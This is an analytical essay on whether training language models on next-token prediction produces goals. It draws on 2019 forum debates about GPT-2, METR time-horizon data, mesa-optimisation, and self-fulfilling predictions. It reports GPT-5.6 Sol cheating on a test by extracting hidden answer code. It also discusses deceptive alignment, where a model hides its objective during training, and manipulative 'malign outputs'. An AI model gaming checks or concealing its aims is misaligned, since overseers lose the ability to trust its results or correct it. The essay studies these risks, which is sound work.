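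Alexander also used the theory to explain GPT-2's mistakes. A waking brain checks its predictions against the senses, but a dreaming brain keeps predicting without that check, as GPT-2 does after its prompt. In his main example, a continuation of a scene from *The Lord of the Rings*, the heroes fight the orcs and make brave speeches afterwards, but characters come and go for no reason and the text is inconsistent about whether there is one Ring or two. Alexander admitted that he did not understand the neuroscience of why unchecked prediction would be dreamlike. His simplest suggestion was that any poor prediction machine sounds like this, whether it is GPT-2 or a brain running at 5% capacity overnight.

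His second post that week, *GPT-2 as step toward general intelligence* (Alexander, 2019), answered the complaint that GPT-2 only matches patterns. Alexander argued that a careless plagiarist copies a sentence, a better one rewords it, and the best keeps only the idea, which nobody calls plagiarism. He thought human originality was this sort of blending, done more finely. He put most weight on abilities that nobody had taught GPT-2, such as counting from one to five or matching a phrase to its acronym. In a more formal example, Radford and colleagues had reported that GPT-2 scored 55 on CoQA, a test of answering questions about a passage. This matched or beat three of four baseline systems, although GPT-2 had not used the test's roughly 127,000 training examples.

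Alexander then imagined giving the prompt "P ≠ NP" to a predictor with almost unlimited data and computing power. P ≠ NP is the unproved conjecture that some problems are much harder to solve than their solutions are to check. He argued that the simplest model that predicts the next step of any proof would probably have the same structure as mathematics itself, or as the brains of mathematicians, so it could continue until it had a proof. But a predictor continues with what people would probably write, and much of what people have written about P ≠ NP is mistaken. A perfect model of mathematicians would also reproduce their failed attempts. Even if the proof were correct, the thought experiment is about intelligence and doesn't address aims. Alexander himself called it an exaggeration to say that the brain only predicts.

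### The lookup table that could not plan

These disagreements came up together in the discussion under *Does GPT-2 Understand Anything?* Summers-Stay had asked GPT-2 what "decapitated" means in a sentence about Indiana Jones ducking as he enters a cave. Most of the first ten answers involved killing or cutting something off, although only one clearly mentioned a head. He thought this showed that GPT-2 had an approximate concept of the word. He also argued that if someone blocks the word GPT-2 was about to use, it will express the same idea in other words, so it is fair to say that it "wants" to express that idea.

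That is a very small version of the test suggested by Grace's definition of goal-directed behaviour, which is whether a system finds another route to the same outcome. But the outcome here is the meaning of a phrase, and synonyms are likely to appear in the same places anyway. So the example supports Summers-Stay's claim about concepts better than it supports any claim about wants.

A sceptical commenter called GPT-2 "a remixing engine" and compared it to a compressed giant lookup table (GLUT), an imaginary program that stores a reply to every possible input. Summers-Stay replied that GPT-2 could form original, though not very insightful, concepts by remixing, as a three-year-old can. For the sceptic, understanding also required knowing why one holds a belief and being able to act on that knowledge. Summers-Stay then agreed that they had much the same picture of GPT-2 but were using the word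 "understand" differently.

The word "compressed" does most of the work in the sceptic's comparison. With 50,257 tokens and room for 1,024 of them, GPT-2 has about

$$50{,}257^{1024} \approx 10^{4814}$$

possible full-length inputs, and only 1.5 billion parameters. It can't have stored an answer for more than a negligible fraction of them, so it has to compute nearly all its answers from regularities that many texts share. A concept is at least partly a regularity of that kind. Nor would a real lookup table be harmless by definition. A table that listed the best move for every chess position would beat any human player, even though it did no thinking during the game.

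Elsewhere in the thread, a commenter asked what score on the SAT, the American university entrance test, would convince the sceptics. The commenter would accept a mixture of lookup tables as intelligence if it behaved like a person with an IQ above 120. One sceptic answered that GPT-2 didn't behave like that, and that it could not form plans, work towards long-term goals or "really operate as an agent at all". The commenter replied that they would see how things turned out.

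### What larger models settled

The critics were right that GPT-2 lacked competence. Some of them also made the much stronger claim that a system trained on prediction could never become competent, which later models weakened. One commenter on Constantin's essay expected the practical limits of statistical models to keep them from common-sense reasoning, and recommended a return to logic. Constantin herself wrote, more carefully, that effortful reasoning was generally beyond the machine learning of the time. Marcus also wrote that the experiment had failed "so far", but he recommended other approaches.

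Some evidence against the stronger claim already existed in February 2019. Radford and colleagues found that performance across tasks rose log-linearly with model size, so multiplying the number of parameters by a given factor brought a roughly similar gain each time. Such a trend can stop, but it was a reason to try a larger model before giving up on the method. OpenAI did so in 2020 with GPT-3, which it also trained to predict the next token. *Scaling hypothesis*, an essay by Gwern Branwen, describes GPT-3's success on challenges that people had put forward as obstacles to AI, and its unexpected ability to learn new tasks from the prompt.

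GPT-3 is the clearest evidence here because OpenAI changed the scale much more than the method. The leading models of 2026 are far more capable, but their developers also train them with rewards and let them write out reasoning before they answer. Their success shows that systems built on next-token prediction can do long, exact work, but not that prediction alone would have been enough.

The written reasoning seems to matter a great deal. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models on 43 benchmarks without letting them write any reasoning first ("CoT" stands for chain of thought). Without written reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 correctly answered about half of the questions that take people roughly three minutes. With written reasoning and tools, models of similar strength can do software tasks that take people hours. The tasks differ, so the comparison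 is loose, but it fits Constantin's distinction between autopilot and concentration fairly well. It also fits GPT-2's difficulty with plans, because a model that writes down its intermediate steps can read a plan back instead of reconstructing it at every token.

### How long the work can now be

METR, an organisation in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, has the best-known measure of long coherent work. It collects tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long each would take a human expert. Then it gives the tasks to an AI agent, meaning here a model plus a scaffold, which is software that supplies tools and feeds the results back to the model. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR fits a logistic curve to the agent's successes and failures. The curve can be written as

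$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the human time for a task, $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the 50% time horizon, the length at which the curve predicts success half the time.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) uses 228 tasks and gives the first three estimates below. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), and the one for Claude Mythos Preview comes from The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. METR published the last estimate in June 2026. Anthropic makes the Claude models, and OpenAI makes the others.

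| Model | 50% time horizon | METR's confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | about 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | about 3 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | beyond the reliable range |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 hours, counting cheating as failure | 5 to 40 hours |

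GPT-2 is the earliest model on METR's trend, in which the time horizon doubled about every 196 days from 2019. Since 2024 it has doubled about every 89 days. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that a correction METR made in March 2026 lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, so the figures for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 are probably somewhat high.

The recent numbers are very uncertain because the tasks are nearly too short to test the newest models. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and only five of the 228 tasks are that long, as The Decoder notes. For most tasks of eight hours or more, METR estimated the human time rather than measuring it. A 50% success rate is also a low standard for most work. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that on METR's older set of tasks,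 Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% but only 27 minutes at 80%.

METR's tasks are also tidier than ordinary work. They are self-contained and have success criteria that a program can check, and METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, that horizons on real work are much shorter and, at OpenAI, have grown more slowly than METR's trend predicts. If he is right, the numbers in the table are a poor guide to what these models can do in an office. But even a one-hour horizon would be far beyond GPT-2, which could not count three trophies.

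### Why long work does not reveal a goal

The horizon measures task difficulty, and METR stresses that it is not how long a system can act on its own. Agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. The agent gets its aim from an instruction, written by someone at METR or one of its contributors, at the start of each run. The run stops when the agent finishes or reaches a limit on time or tokens.

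Long tasks require something that looks like pursuing a goal. METR's typical long task resembles debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault. METR would not count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task. An agent that succeeds at a long task keeps finding new routes to the same result, which meets Grace's standard for as long as the run lasts. So the model, the scaffold and the instruction together behave as if they had the assigned goal. METR's measurement doesn't show whether the model would favour any particular outcome under a different instruction. A model with a hidden long-term aim could get the same score as one that only carries out assignments, since it would have good reason to do well.

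The 2019 post *GPT-2* argued that text can intervene in human affairs only if its producer is a social actor with interests, and that GPT-2's text would serve whatever purpose a person had for it. The first claim is too strong, because a false story can persuade readers even if its producer has no interests. The second claim doesn't depend on GPT-2 being incompetent, so improvements in time horizons don't refute it.

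How a model completes a task can reveal more about its aims than the length of the task. In one of METR's tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. If METR counted such cheating as success, the model's time horizon would rise from 11.3 hours to more than 270. An agent that does this seems to favour passing the check over doing the work, even though nobody asked it to. But METR thinks the wording of prompts and instructions also affects how often models cheat. To find out whether the cheating reflects a lasting preference or a response to one set of instructions, someone would have to change the instructions and see whether it continued.

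## Whether training on prediction gives a model a goal

The worry in 2019 was that training might form a goal in a model's weights that nobody had written down and that would stay there whatever the prompt. In METR's tests of agents, by contrast, somebody writes down the goal at the start of the run. Participants in two LessWrong threads about GPT-2 debated whether training on prediction alone could produce a goal in the weights. They were often thinking aloud, and one called themselves "just a novice speculating", but later and more careful discussions have mostly refined the same few arguments.

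### Executing a behaviour

*Two small experiments on GPT-2* describes two tests of the smallest model. In one, the author gave GPT-2 a list of 20 questions about whether various things were good, half answered yes and half no, and then asked another. GPT-2 answered "No" 37 times out of 40 and did no better than chance. The other test used Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, which repeats the pattern "Moloch in X!" Given some lines of the poem, GPT-2 continued the pattern, even when the author changed "Moloch" to "Lomoch" in Ginsberg's lines. But when the author made the same change in a continuation GPT-2 had written, the model produced unrelated text. The author concluded that GPT-2 had not picked up the pattern from the prompt, but had probably learned it from a copy of *Howl* in the training data and needed a strong enough cue to reproduce it.

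A commenter in the thread called a language model "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". The terms come from Scott Alexander, who explained them in 2011 in *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*. His robot rolls forward, scans the scene with a camera and fires a laser at anything blue. Its program contains a rule for what to do when the camera detects blue, but nothing about how much blue there should be. An observer might conclude that the robot is trying to reduce the amount of blue in the world, but if a grey projector casts a blue hologram, the robot shoots at the hologram every time and ignores the projector.

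In the *Howl* test, GPT-2 behaved rather like the robot. A system aiming for lines about Moloch could have produced them from either altered prompt. But the test involved very few trials, and larger models are much better at picking up a pattern from a prompt. The test therefore mainly illustrates what executing a behaviour looks like, and doesn't show that every predictor must work that way.

The commenter who compared language models with Deep Blue held that no choice of next word would result in a model seizing resources. That part of the comparison is weak because words, unlike chess moves, can change what people do. A model could, for example, write a message that persuades an engineer to buy more servers. The more important difference is that Deep Blue ranks moves by what they lead to on the board, while GPT-2's training does not rank words by their consequences. The commenter came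 close to this point when they said that a language model's value function "doesn't assign a high value to words" that would get its hardware upgraded.

### From modelling the world to acting on it

The opponent in that exchange granted that the Deep Blue argument would work for something that was "merely a language model". But they argued that a system that can answer any question must be able to model the external world and predict what it would do in various circumstances.

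It is reasonable to infer that a system trained to predict text learns a model of the world, but acting on that model requires more. The system has to represent its own outputs as having effects, work out the effects of the outputs available to it, and produce the one whose effects rank highest. Training on text could teach a language model a lot about effects, because the web has many descriptions of what computers do and how people respond to messages. But using that knowledge to rank outputs is a further step, and GPT-2's loss rewards it only where the highest-ranked output happens to be what the human author wrote.

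Suppose a model has learned from meeting minutes that a particular argument usually wins a department more computers. A good predictor will give that argument a high probability in the minutes of a budget meeting and a very low one in a soup recipe. An agent that wanted computers would have a reason to work the argument into the recipe, even if it had learned exactly the same things about computers and budgets as the predictor.

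A predictor can also gain ability by copying, which the opponent's argument leaves out. Someone who copies a grandmaster's moves will play well without looking ahead, because the grandmaster has already done so. Similarly, GPT-2's training data contained the results of a great deal of human reasoning about consequences, and a model can learn to reproduce those results without repeating the reasoning.

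This explanation helps less with questions that nobody has answered. Steven Byrnes discussed them in *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, a post from the summer of 2019. Self-supervised learning trains a model to predict a hidden part of the data from the rest, and for GPT-2 the hidden part is the next token. Byrnes imagined a journal article that describes a treated cell but leaves out how it looked under the microscope. A model that understood biology better would predict the missing description better, even if it already understood more than any biologist. Someone could then describe an experiment that nobody had run and ask the model for the result.

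One reader replied that the model would still be looking for the most probable text, so it would learn to be unreliable on topics where people write unreliable things. They also thought that finding a cure for Alzheimer's disease would take a long series of logical steps, each narrowing the possibilities, so a model that could state a cure would have to contain some kind of search, even if no one had programmed it in. That seems plausible, and it shifts the dispute from what information a model contains to what kind of computation training produces in it.

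### Whether the training process could have aims

Another participant in *Two small experiments on GPT-2* was concerned about the training process, which explicitly minimises prediction error, rather than the finished model. The participant argued that if the training algorithm were as complex as a superhuman language model, it might tamper with its own reward function, gather information or try to acquire resources.

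The algorithm that trained GPT-2 is a variant of gradient descent, which repeats one small calculation:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta\, \nabla L_k(\theta_k)$$

Here $\theta_k$ is the parameters after $k$ steps, $L_k$ is the loss on the current batch of text, and $\nabla L_k$ measures how that loss would change if each parameter moved slightly. $\eta$ is a small number that sets the step size. Nothing in the calculation represents a computer, a person or a future batch. A commenter replied that students learn gradient descent in their second year of university, and that the variants in use take well under a page of code. The commenter's better reason for doubt was that training is a search for a *model* that explains the data, whereas acquiring resources requires a search for a *plan*.

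The participant answered that researchers were also automating the design of neural networks, and that a good system for this would form theories and plan experiments. The commenter doubted that it would need to plan far ahead, and argued that even if it did, it would only plan what to learn next, just as DeepMind's AlphaGo planned its moves brilliantly but made no plans to manipulate people. This argument is conclusive for GPT-2, whose optimiser was fixed and simple. It would be much less reassuring about an AI system that designs other systems by running code on a computer network, because that system could take actions that affect the outside world.

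### The "current inference" argument

The most elaborate argument that training on prediction gives a model a goal appeared in *Implications of GPT-2*. Gurkenglas, who wrote the opening post, had called GPT-2 a source of superintelligence that "doesn't automatically run into utility maximizers". A commenter tried to describe how a utility maximizer might appear anyway.

The argument starts from the fact that training often minimises more than the prediction loss. A network with enough parameters could get a perfect score by storing the training text and looking it up, which would be useless on new text. Developers therefore often add a penalty for large weights, so that training minimises something like

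$$L(\theta) + \lambda \sum_i \theta_i^2$$

where $\lambda$ sets how heavily the penalty counts. This favours simpler solutions that carry over to new text. The commenter then supposed that the simple solution training finds is a network with a goal of its own, which is to minimise the expected loss at the end of the current inference. An inference here is a single run of the network, producing a single prediction.

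Such a network would not care about the future as such. But it might be unable to tell which of many identical runs it was in. Suppose that one particular output would lead people to run the network many more times on the same text, in circumstances where that output counted as perfectly correct. If the network treats itself as equally likely to be in any of these runs, its expected loss is

$$\frac{\ell_0 + N \cdot 0}{N + 1}$$

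where $\ell_0$ is the loss in the original run and $N$ is the number of extra runs. Say that an honest prediction would cost 2 and the strange output costs 9 in the original run. With 999 extra runs, the strange output has an expected loss of 0.009, so the network would choose it. The commenter called this a "malign output", because the text might have to manipulate somebody in order to bring the extra runs about.

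In reply, a defender of GPT-2 asked why a system concerned only with its next token would have any notion of future runs, since "future" is just a word in the texts it predicts. The commenter's reasoning also seemed to require an unusual decision theory, in which a system creates copies of itself because it would want them to do the same for it. The defender pointed out that training would discourage this, because a strange output during training is a bad prediction and leads to no extra runs. The defender then asked what it could mean to minimise the loss while generating text.

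That last question does not settle the matter, because a network could in principle contain a goal that refers to a score nobody computes any more, just as a person can go on trying to please a parent who has died. But the person's history explains their wish, while the commenter had only assumed that training would produce the network's goal. The defender accused the commenter of "imagining ghosts in the machine".

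The commenter eventually conceded most of this. They now thought that a trained predictor "attempts" only to do well on the kind of data it was trained on, unless it contains an inner optimiser, but said they needed to think more about it. The concession improves the argument because it clarifies that anyone who claims the model has some other goal would have to show that training on text produces a search process with its own objective.

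### How training could produce an inner optimiser

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, gave the standard account in June 2019, four months after GPT-2's announcement. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. By this definition, GPT-2's training process is an optimiser, but the network it produces may or may not be. A trained network that is an optimiser is called a mesa-optimiser, and its objective may differ from the one used in training. The paper's main example is evolution, which selected humans for reproduction, yet humans make plans and use contraception.

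Training might favour a network that searches, because a compact search procedure can replace a huge number of separate rules and handle situations that no rule covers. Hubinger and colleagues also mention human modelling, which applies directly to GPT-2. People often plan, so a system that predicts people may need machinery for reasoning about plans, and it could reuse that machinery to make its own plans.

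An inner optimiser with the wrong objective would usually make bad predictions, and training would correct it. Hubinger and colleagues describe an exception they call deceptive alignment, in which the inner optimiser performs well in training to avoid having its objective changed. They say this requires the inner optimiser to have an objective that extends beyond a single parameter update, to understand that a training process is selecting it, and to expect the threat of modification to end at some point.

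GPT-2 almost certainly failed the condition about understanding, since it was so bad at keeping track of trophies. Many web pages describe how language models are trained, and later models can learn from them, so that condition now offers little protection. The condition about the objective matters more for predictors. If training on prediction produces an inner objective at all, the most natural candidate is predicting the present token well, and a system with that objective has nothing to gain by waiting. Deceptive alignment requires training to produce a longer-lasting objective, which the loss does not require.

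A commenter in *Two small experiments on GPT-2* had already named the route that worried them most. Citing a recent post, they suggested that a system trained to predict agents who reason about consequences may end up searching among candidates that include such agents. Another participant connected this to an argument that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had made in 2016 about an idealised predictor. That predictor considers every possible computer program and gives the data $x$ the probability

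$$M(x) = \sum_{p \,:\, U(p) \text{ begins with } x} 2^{-|p|}$$

where $U$ is a universal computer, $p$ is a program and $|p|$ is its length in bits. A program that is 10 bits shorter than another gets 1,024 times the weight. Some short programs might simulate entire universes, and some of those universes might contain intelligent beings. If the beings worked out that somebody was using their universe to make predictions, they could predict accurately for a while and then change the output to suit themselves.

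Christiano thought this might be true of the advanced systems people will actually build, but he did not think it likely. It does not come close to describing GPT-2, which has a fixed number of layers and does the same limited amount of computation for every token. A weaker version of the claim about prediction does apply to language models. The best way to predict a strong chess player's move is often to look for a good move, so a network trained on chess games might learn to search. But it would be searching for the move the player will make, so for a weak player it should predict a blunder.

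### Searching without steering

In the comments on *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, a reader raised the same worry about inner optimisers, which the thread called daemons. Byrnes answered that he pictured a trained world-model as an enormous collection of concepts and connections between them. He argued that this was "a passive data structure" and therefore not a daemon in the usual sense. A separate algorithm, which people had written and understood, would read and edit it. He accepted that this algorithm could behave pathologically, but people would at least know where to look for the problem.

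The reply works well for the system Byrnes was imagining, in which knowledge and processing are separate. They are not separate in GPT-2, whose weights both store what it has learned and determine the calculations it performs on each text. Byrnes gave a transformer trained by gradient descent as an example of a known algorithm whose contents are "a hard-to-interpret complicated mess". An inner optimiser, if there were one, would be part of those contents.

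Byrnes expected future predictors to do a lot of search, which he did not consider dangerous in itself. He compared it to a program looking for a word in a document. He would worry if the search algorithm seized more computing power or if its result was manipulative. He saw no way for either to happen under the restrictions he proposed, which included fixing the training data in advance and freezing the model after training. His critic worried instead that a deep search for ways to make Alzheimer's disease go away might turn up a solution that technically qualified but was horrible. Someone who followed that advice could be harmed even if the system did not have the goal of getting anyone to follow it.

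Joar Skalse, one of Hubinger's co-authors, distinguished two kinds of optimiser in *Two senses of "optimizer"*, a post from August 2019. One kind solves a computational problem, as a program does when it finds the cheapest set of delivery routes. The other pushes its surroundings towards some state, as a person does. Skalse objected to the common assumption that a powerful enough solver will start to steer the world. A route planner with unlimited computing power finds the best routes sooner, but it does not seize more computers, because it only searches through possible routes.

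This distinction greatly weakens the claim that GPT-2 is dangerous because training optimises it. It doesn't rule out inner optimisers, since a solver that searches over networks could find a network that steers. The definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization* covers both solvers and systems that steer. Evidence that a language model searches internally would therefore satisfy the definition, but researchers would still have to find out what the model searches for and whether it steers anything.

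### Look-ahead and hidden objectives

In 2020, after the release of GPT-3, John Maxwell renewed the case for search in *Why GPT wants to mesa-optimize*. He argued that a next-word predictor has an incentive to look ahead, because the right next word depends on what comes later in the sentence. To choose between "a" and "an", for instance, a model needs some idea of the word that follows. Maxwell suggested that training a model to fill gaps using the words on both sides might weaken this incentive, because the later words would already be available.

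The incentive is real, but the look-ahead it favours is of a particular kind. The probability of the next token can be written as a sum over all the ways $z$ in which the text might continue after it:

$$p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_z p(x_t, z \mid x_{<t})$$

A predictor that considers possible continuations should weight each by how likely it is, while an agent also weights outcomes by how good they are, using the function $U$ in the formula for choosing an action. Training on prediction rewards a model for correctly predicting that a sentence will end badly, but not for preventing that ending.

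A later exchange on the same forums was about whether a good enough predictor would become a consequentialist anyway. One participant argued that it would, because consequentialist reasoning is general and hard prediction problems strongly favour generality. A critic objected that this assumes a fully formed agent confined to the task of predicting, whereas gradient descent builds a model gradually from parts that predict well. The first participant replied that an inner optimiser would look the same as a harmless model throughout training, because it would not know how to do anything else while it was weak and would hide once it understood its situation.

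The critic replied that a model could also behave perfectly in training and then only crash, or show a picture of a paperclip. All these models get the same loss, so the loss is no reason to expect the dangerous one in particular. This is a good reply to anyone who treats the possibility of a hidden objective as evidence for it. The cases aren't quite parallel, though, because planning can improve predictions during training and a tendency to crash later can't. Training can therefore favor the machinery for planning.

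The critic also argued that an agent could not learn to hide perfectly without first getting caught. It would sometimes mistake training for real use and make a bad prediction in order to influence something, and training would then change the parameters responsible. Learning not to plan in this way seems easier than learning to plan without being detected. The proponent admitted not knowing which kind of model training would favour, and neither proposed an experiment that could settle the question. The critic's account is more plausible for a system trained only on finished text, because trying to influence the world never benefits such a system during training.

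*How would a language model become goal directed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives its writer's impression that no one expects a pure next-word predictor, even a much better one, to become power-seeking. The writer expected the danger to come from combining language models with other methods, such as reinforcement learning. "No one" is too strong, as the exchange about consequentialist predictors shows, but it was sensible to emphasize what developers add to prediction.

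### What researchers have found inside models

Interpretability research, which examines a network's internal activity, can now test parts of this. Von Oswald and colleagues reported a fairly clear inner optimiser in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023). They trained small transformers to predict sequences from simple artificial systems. The networks learned to fit a small model to each sequence, using steps that resemble gradient descent, and then predicted from that model. This is an optimiser in Skalse's sense of a solver. Its objective is only to fit the given sequence, so the result does not support the idea that training on prediction produces long-term aims.

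The best-known evidence of planning in a full-sized language model is in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, it already had internal representations of "rabbit" and "habit", and it then wrote a line ending in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the representation of "rabbit", the line ended in "habit" instead. When they inserted "green", the model wrote a different line that led up to "green".

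The whole line changed when the researchers intervened, which is much stronger evidence of planning than a good rhyme would be. The model had a target word and produced a line that led to it suitably. This goes well beyond Summers-Stay's example of GPT-2 rephrasing an idea. But the target was a few tokens away, in a poem somebody had requested. Anthropic had also trained Claude 3.5 Haiku to be an assistant, so the result can't show what training on prediction alone produces.

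Nainani and colleagues came closer to that question in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) by comparing two versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. One was trained only to predict text, and the other was trained further to follow instructions. On the couplet task, Gemma improvised, whereas Claude had planned. On short programming problems, Gemma sometimes planned and sometimes improvised, even from one token to the next. The prediction-only version could already plan, and the further training refined that ability. So prediction can teach a model to plan for a later token, at least occasionally, but a model that switches between planning and improvising within a few lines of code looks very unlike one with a standing objective.

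Finding a standing objective is harder, because researchers don't know in advance what it would be. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested the available methods in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit known flaws in the systems that scored it, then asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, and the one that failed had no access to the model's weights or training data. Such an audit can therefore find a hidden objective when the auditors have good access. The studies of rhymes and programming problems did not test for one, so the fact that they reported no long-term goals is weak evidence that prediction-only models have none.

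## Whether a predictor would steer events to make its predictions come true

An inner optimiser is dangerous because its objective may be something other than accurate prediction. Another argument from 2019 was that even a predictor with accuracy as its only objective could interfere with events to make them easier to predict, since a prediction can influence what happens when people read it.

*Predictors as Agents* made this argument, but its author later withdrew it. The author, who writes as interstice, described the post in August 2019 as a few months old, so it dates from roughly the time of GPT-2. Unlike GPT-2, the model in its example receives video from a camera in an AI laboratory and learns to predict what the camera will record. People there ask the model how a research project or a new hire will turn out, and they act on the answer. The model's predictions therefore change what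 the camera later records, and a capable enough model would learn this.

Such a model could be accurate only by finding a fixed point, a prediction that is still accurate after people react to it. If $f(p)$ is the probability of an event after people see the forecast $p$, a fixed point is any forecast for which $f(p) = p$.

There may be several fixed points, meaning predictions that would come true if made. Suppose two coworkers, Alice and Bob, suspect each other of plotting, and Bob asks the model what Alice will do. If the model predicts that she will denounce him, he spreads rumours about her and she denounces him. If it predicts that she will support him on an important issue, he tries to make peace and she supports him. Interstice argued that the model would output whichever prediction was simpler to make. In an extreme case, a vastly superhuman predictor might find a speech that led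 its hearers to repeat it and then kill themselves, which would make them very predictable. Interstice did not know whether such a speech exists, but thought that a search over many fixed points could easily produce an extreme result.

### Why gradient descent does not look for the easy future

Interstice later added a note to the post saying that the argument was wrong. The note describes a model that assigns 70% probability to prediction A and 30% to prediction B, both of them self-fulfilling. The events the model learns from are then 70% A and 30% B, matching its predictions, so training doesn't change the probabilities. Even if B is much easier to predict in detail, training would improve the model's description of A without moving any probability to B.

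The numbers show where the original argument fails and where it would still work. If $p$ is the probability the model gives to A, and the world produces A exactly that often, the expected loss is the entropy of the forecast:

$$H(p) = -p \log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

At a 70/30 split between A and B, the expected loss is 0.611 nats (the unit that natural logarithms give). A model that always predicts A with certainty, or always predicts B, does better. Its loss is 0, because the outcome it predicts will happen.

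Suppose the developers create thousands of models with random parameters, run each one in the laboratory for a month and keep the model with the lowest loss. They will end up with one that always predicts the same thing. The steering comes from the developers' selection, so the model need not contain any plan. A commenter pointed out that training by random sampling would have this effect, and interstice agreed, adding that reinforcement learning would too.

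Gradient descent works differently. Let the model compute its forecast from a single parameter, $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, and let $x$ be 1 when A happens and 0 when B does. The gradient of the loss is then $p - x$. With a step size of $\eta$, each A raises $\theta$ by $0.3\eta$ and each B lowers it by $0.7\eta$. A happens 70% of the time, so the expected change is

$$0.7 \times 0.3\eta - 0.3 \times 0.7\eta = 0$$

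Individual updates are noisy and the forecast may wander, as interstice acknowledged, but no pull towards certainty comes from its better score.

The two procedures disagree because changing the forecast affects the expected loss in two ways. If $q_i$ is how often outcome $i$ happens and $\ell_i$ is the loss when it does, then

$$\frac{d}{d\theta}\sum_i q_i\,\ell_i = \sum_i q_i\,\frac{d\ell_i}{d\theta} + \sum_i \ell_i\,\frac{dq_i}{d\theta}$$

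The sum with $d\ell_i/d\theta$ measures how changing the forecast would affect its fit to the outcomes that occurred, and it is zero at 70/30. The sum with $dq_i/d\theta$ measures how the forecast changes the outcomes. At 70/30 it is about −0.178, so a procedure that followed it would push the forecast towards certainty. Ordinary gradient descent on recorded outcomes never computes this second sum, because it treats each outcome as fixed. A procedure that compares whole models by their total loss includes it, even if no one intended it to.

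Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, described the same asymmetry in *Partial Agency* (2019). When beliefs and reality don't match, we want the beliefs to change, so optimising for truth should work "only in one direction". Demski explained that training achieves this by evaluating a predictor on one instance at a time.

One of interstice's critics had already shown that a process can find a fixed point without finding the easiest one. The critic's algorithm starts with a forecast, simulates about a million worlds in which people respond to it, moves the forecast 1% of the way towards one that fits those worlds, and repeats this about 10,000 times. In the critic's example, it ended near a fixed point with a higher expected loss than another fixed point. Interstice no longer thought that a predictor would optimise for simpler fixed points, but still expected the outcome to look odd at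 times because those points would get more weight from the start.

### Byrnes's interactive environment

Steven Byrnes reached a similar conclusion on 7 August 2019 and doubted it within two weeks. In *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, he considered the fear that a predictor would threaten people, or hack its own computer, to get easily predicted files containing only zeros. He argued that after a bad prediction, gradient descent edits the model so that it would have done better on that data. If the model stumbled on a strategy for getting easier files, later updates would be just as likely to discard it as to keep it.

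This relied on Byrnes's restriction that developers fix the training data in advance. He also wanted people to ask the model only about imagined worlds without advanced AI, such as how someone there might design a better solar cell. Nobody in the imagined world could react to the answer, so it could not be self-fulfilling. But he expected the model to exploit any pattern it could find. If its computer took longer to read a 1 from memory than a 0, and the model had access to the timing, it would use it to predict the data. He thought ordinary cybersecurity could fix this leak.

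On 20 August, Byrnes published *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions*, which drops the assumption about the data. He called an environment interactive if a system's inputs depend on its previous outputs or internal states. Training a language model in 2019 was not interactive in this sense, because developers downloaded the documents beforehand. But Byrnes thought people would almost certainly put later systems into interactive environments, sometimes on purpose.

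In his main example, someone asks the system to complete the sentence "A promising, under-explored solar cell material is", then trains it on journal articles about whatever material it names so that it can answer follow-up questions. The system has learned that articles about its answer will follow, and its candidates are pyrite and hematite. Suppose articles on pyrite tend to be implausible nonsense, while articles on hematite are perfectly clear. A system that looks for the most coherent overall text might then answer "hematite" partly because of the articles it predicted would follow, even though the user wanted only its best guess about solar cells.

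Interstice objected that a consistent set of probabilities would not produce this error. Suppose the system gives a 60% probability to "pyrite", followed by one of ten confusing articles, and 40% to "hematite", followed by one of two clear ones. If the articles on each material are equally likely, each pyrite article has a probability of 6% and each hematite article has 20%, so the most probable complete text is about hematite. But software that draws one token at a time according to the model's probabilities will still write "pyrite" 60% of the time. Any manipulation comes from searching for the single most probable text, so the fault would be in the method of choosing text, as with GPT-2's endless lists of numbers.

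Byrnes accepted this for a system with consistent probabilities, but doubted people would build one. He expected advanced systems to search with rules of thumb and to make mistakes as people do. If a system rates X as likely and Y as unlikely, and then learns that X causes Y, it should raise its estimate of Y. A system that instead lowers its estimate of X will choose its answers partly by their effects. People often make this mistake, such as when they reject a claim because they dislike what follows from it. Byrnes thought a system would usually make the correct revision but saw no way to guarantee it.

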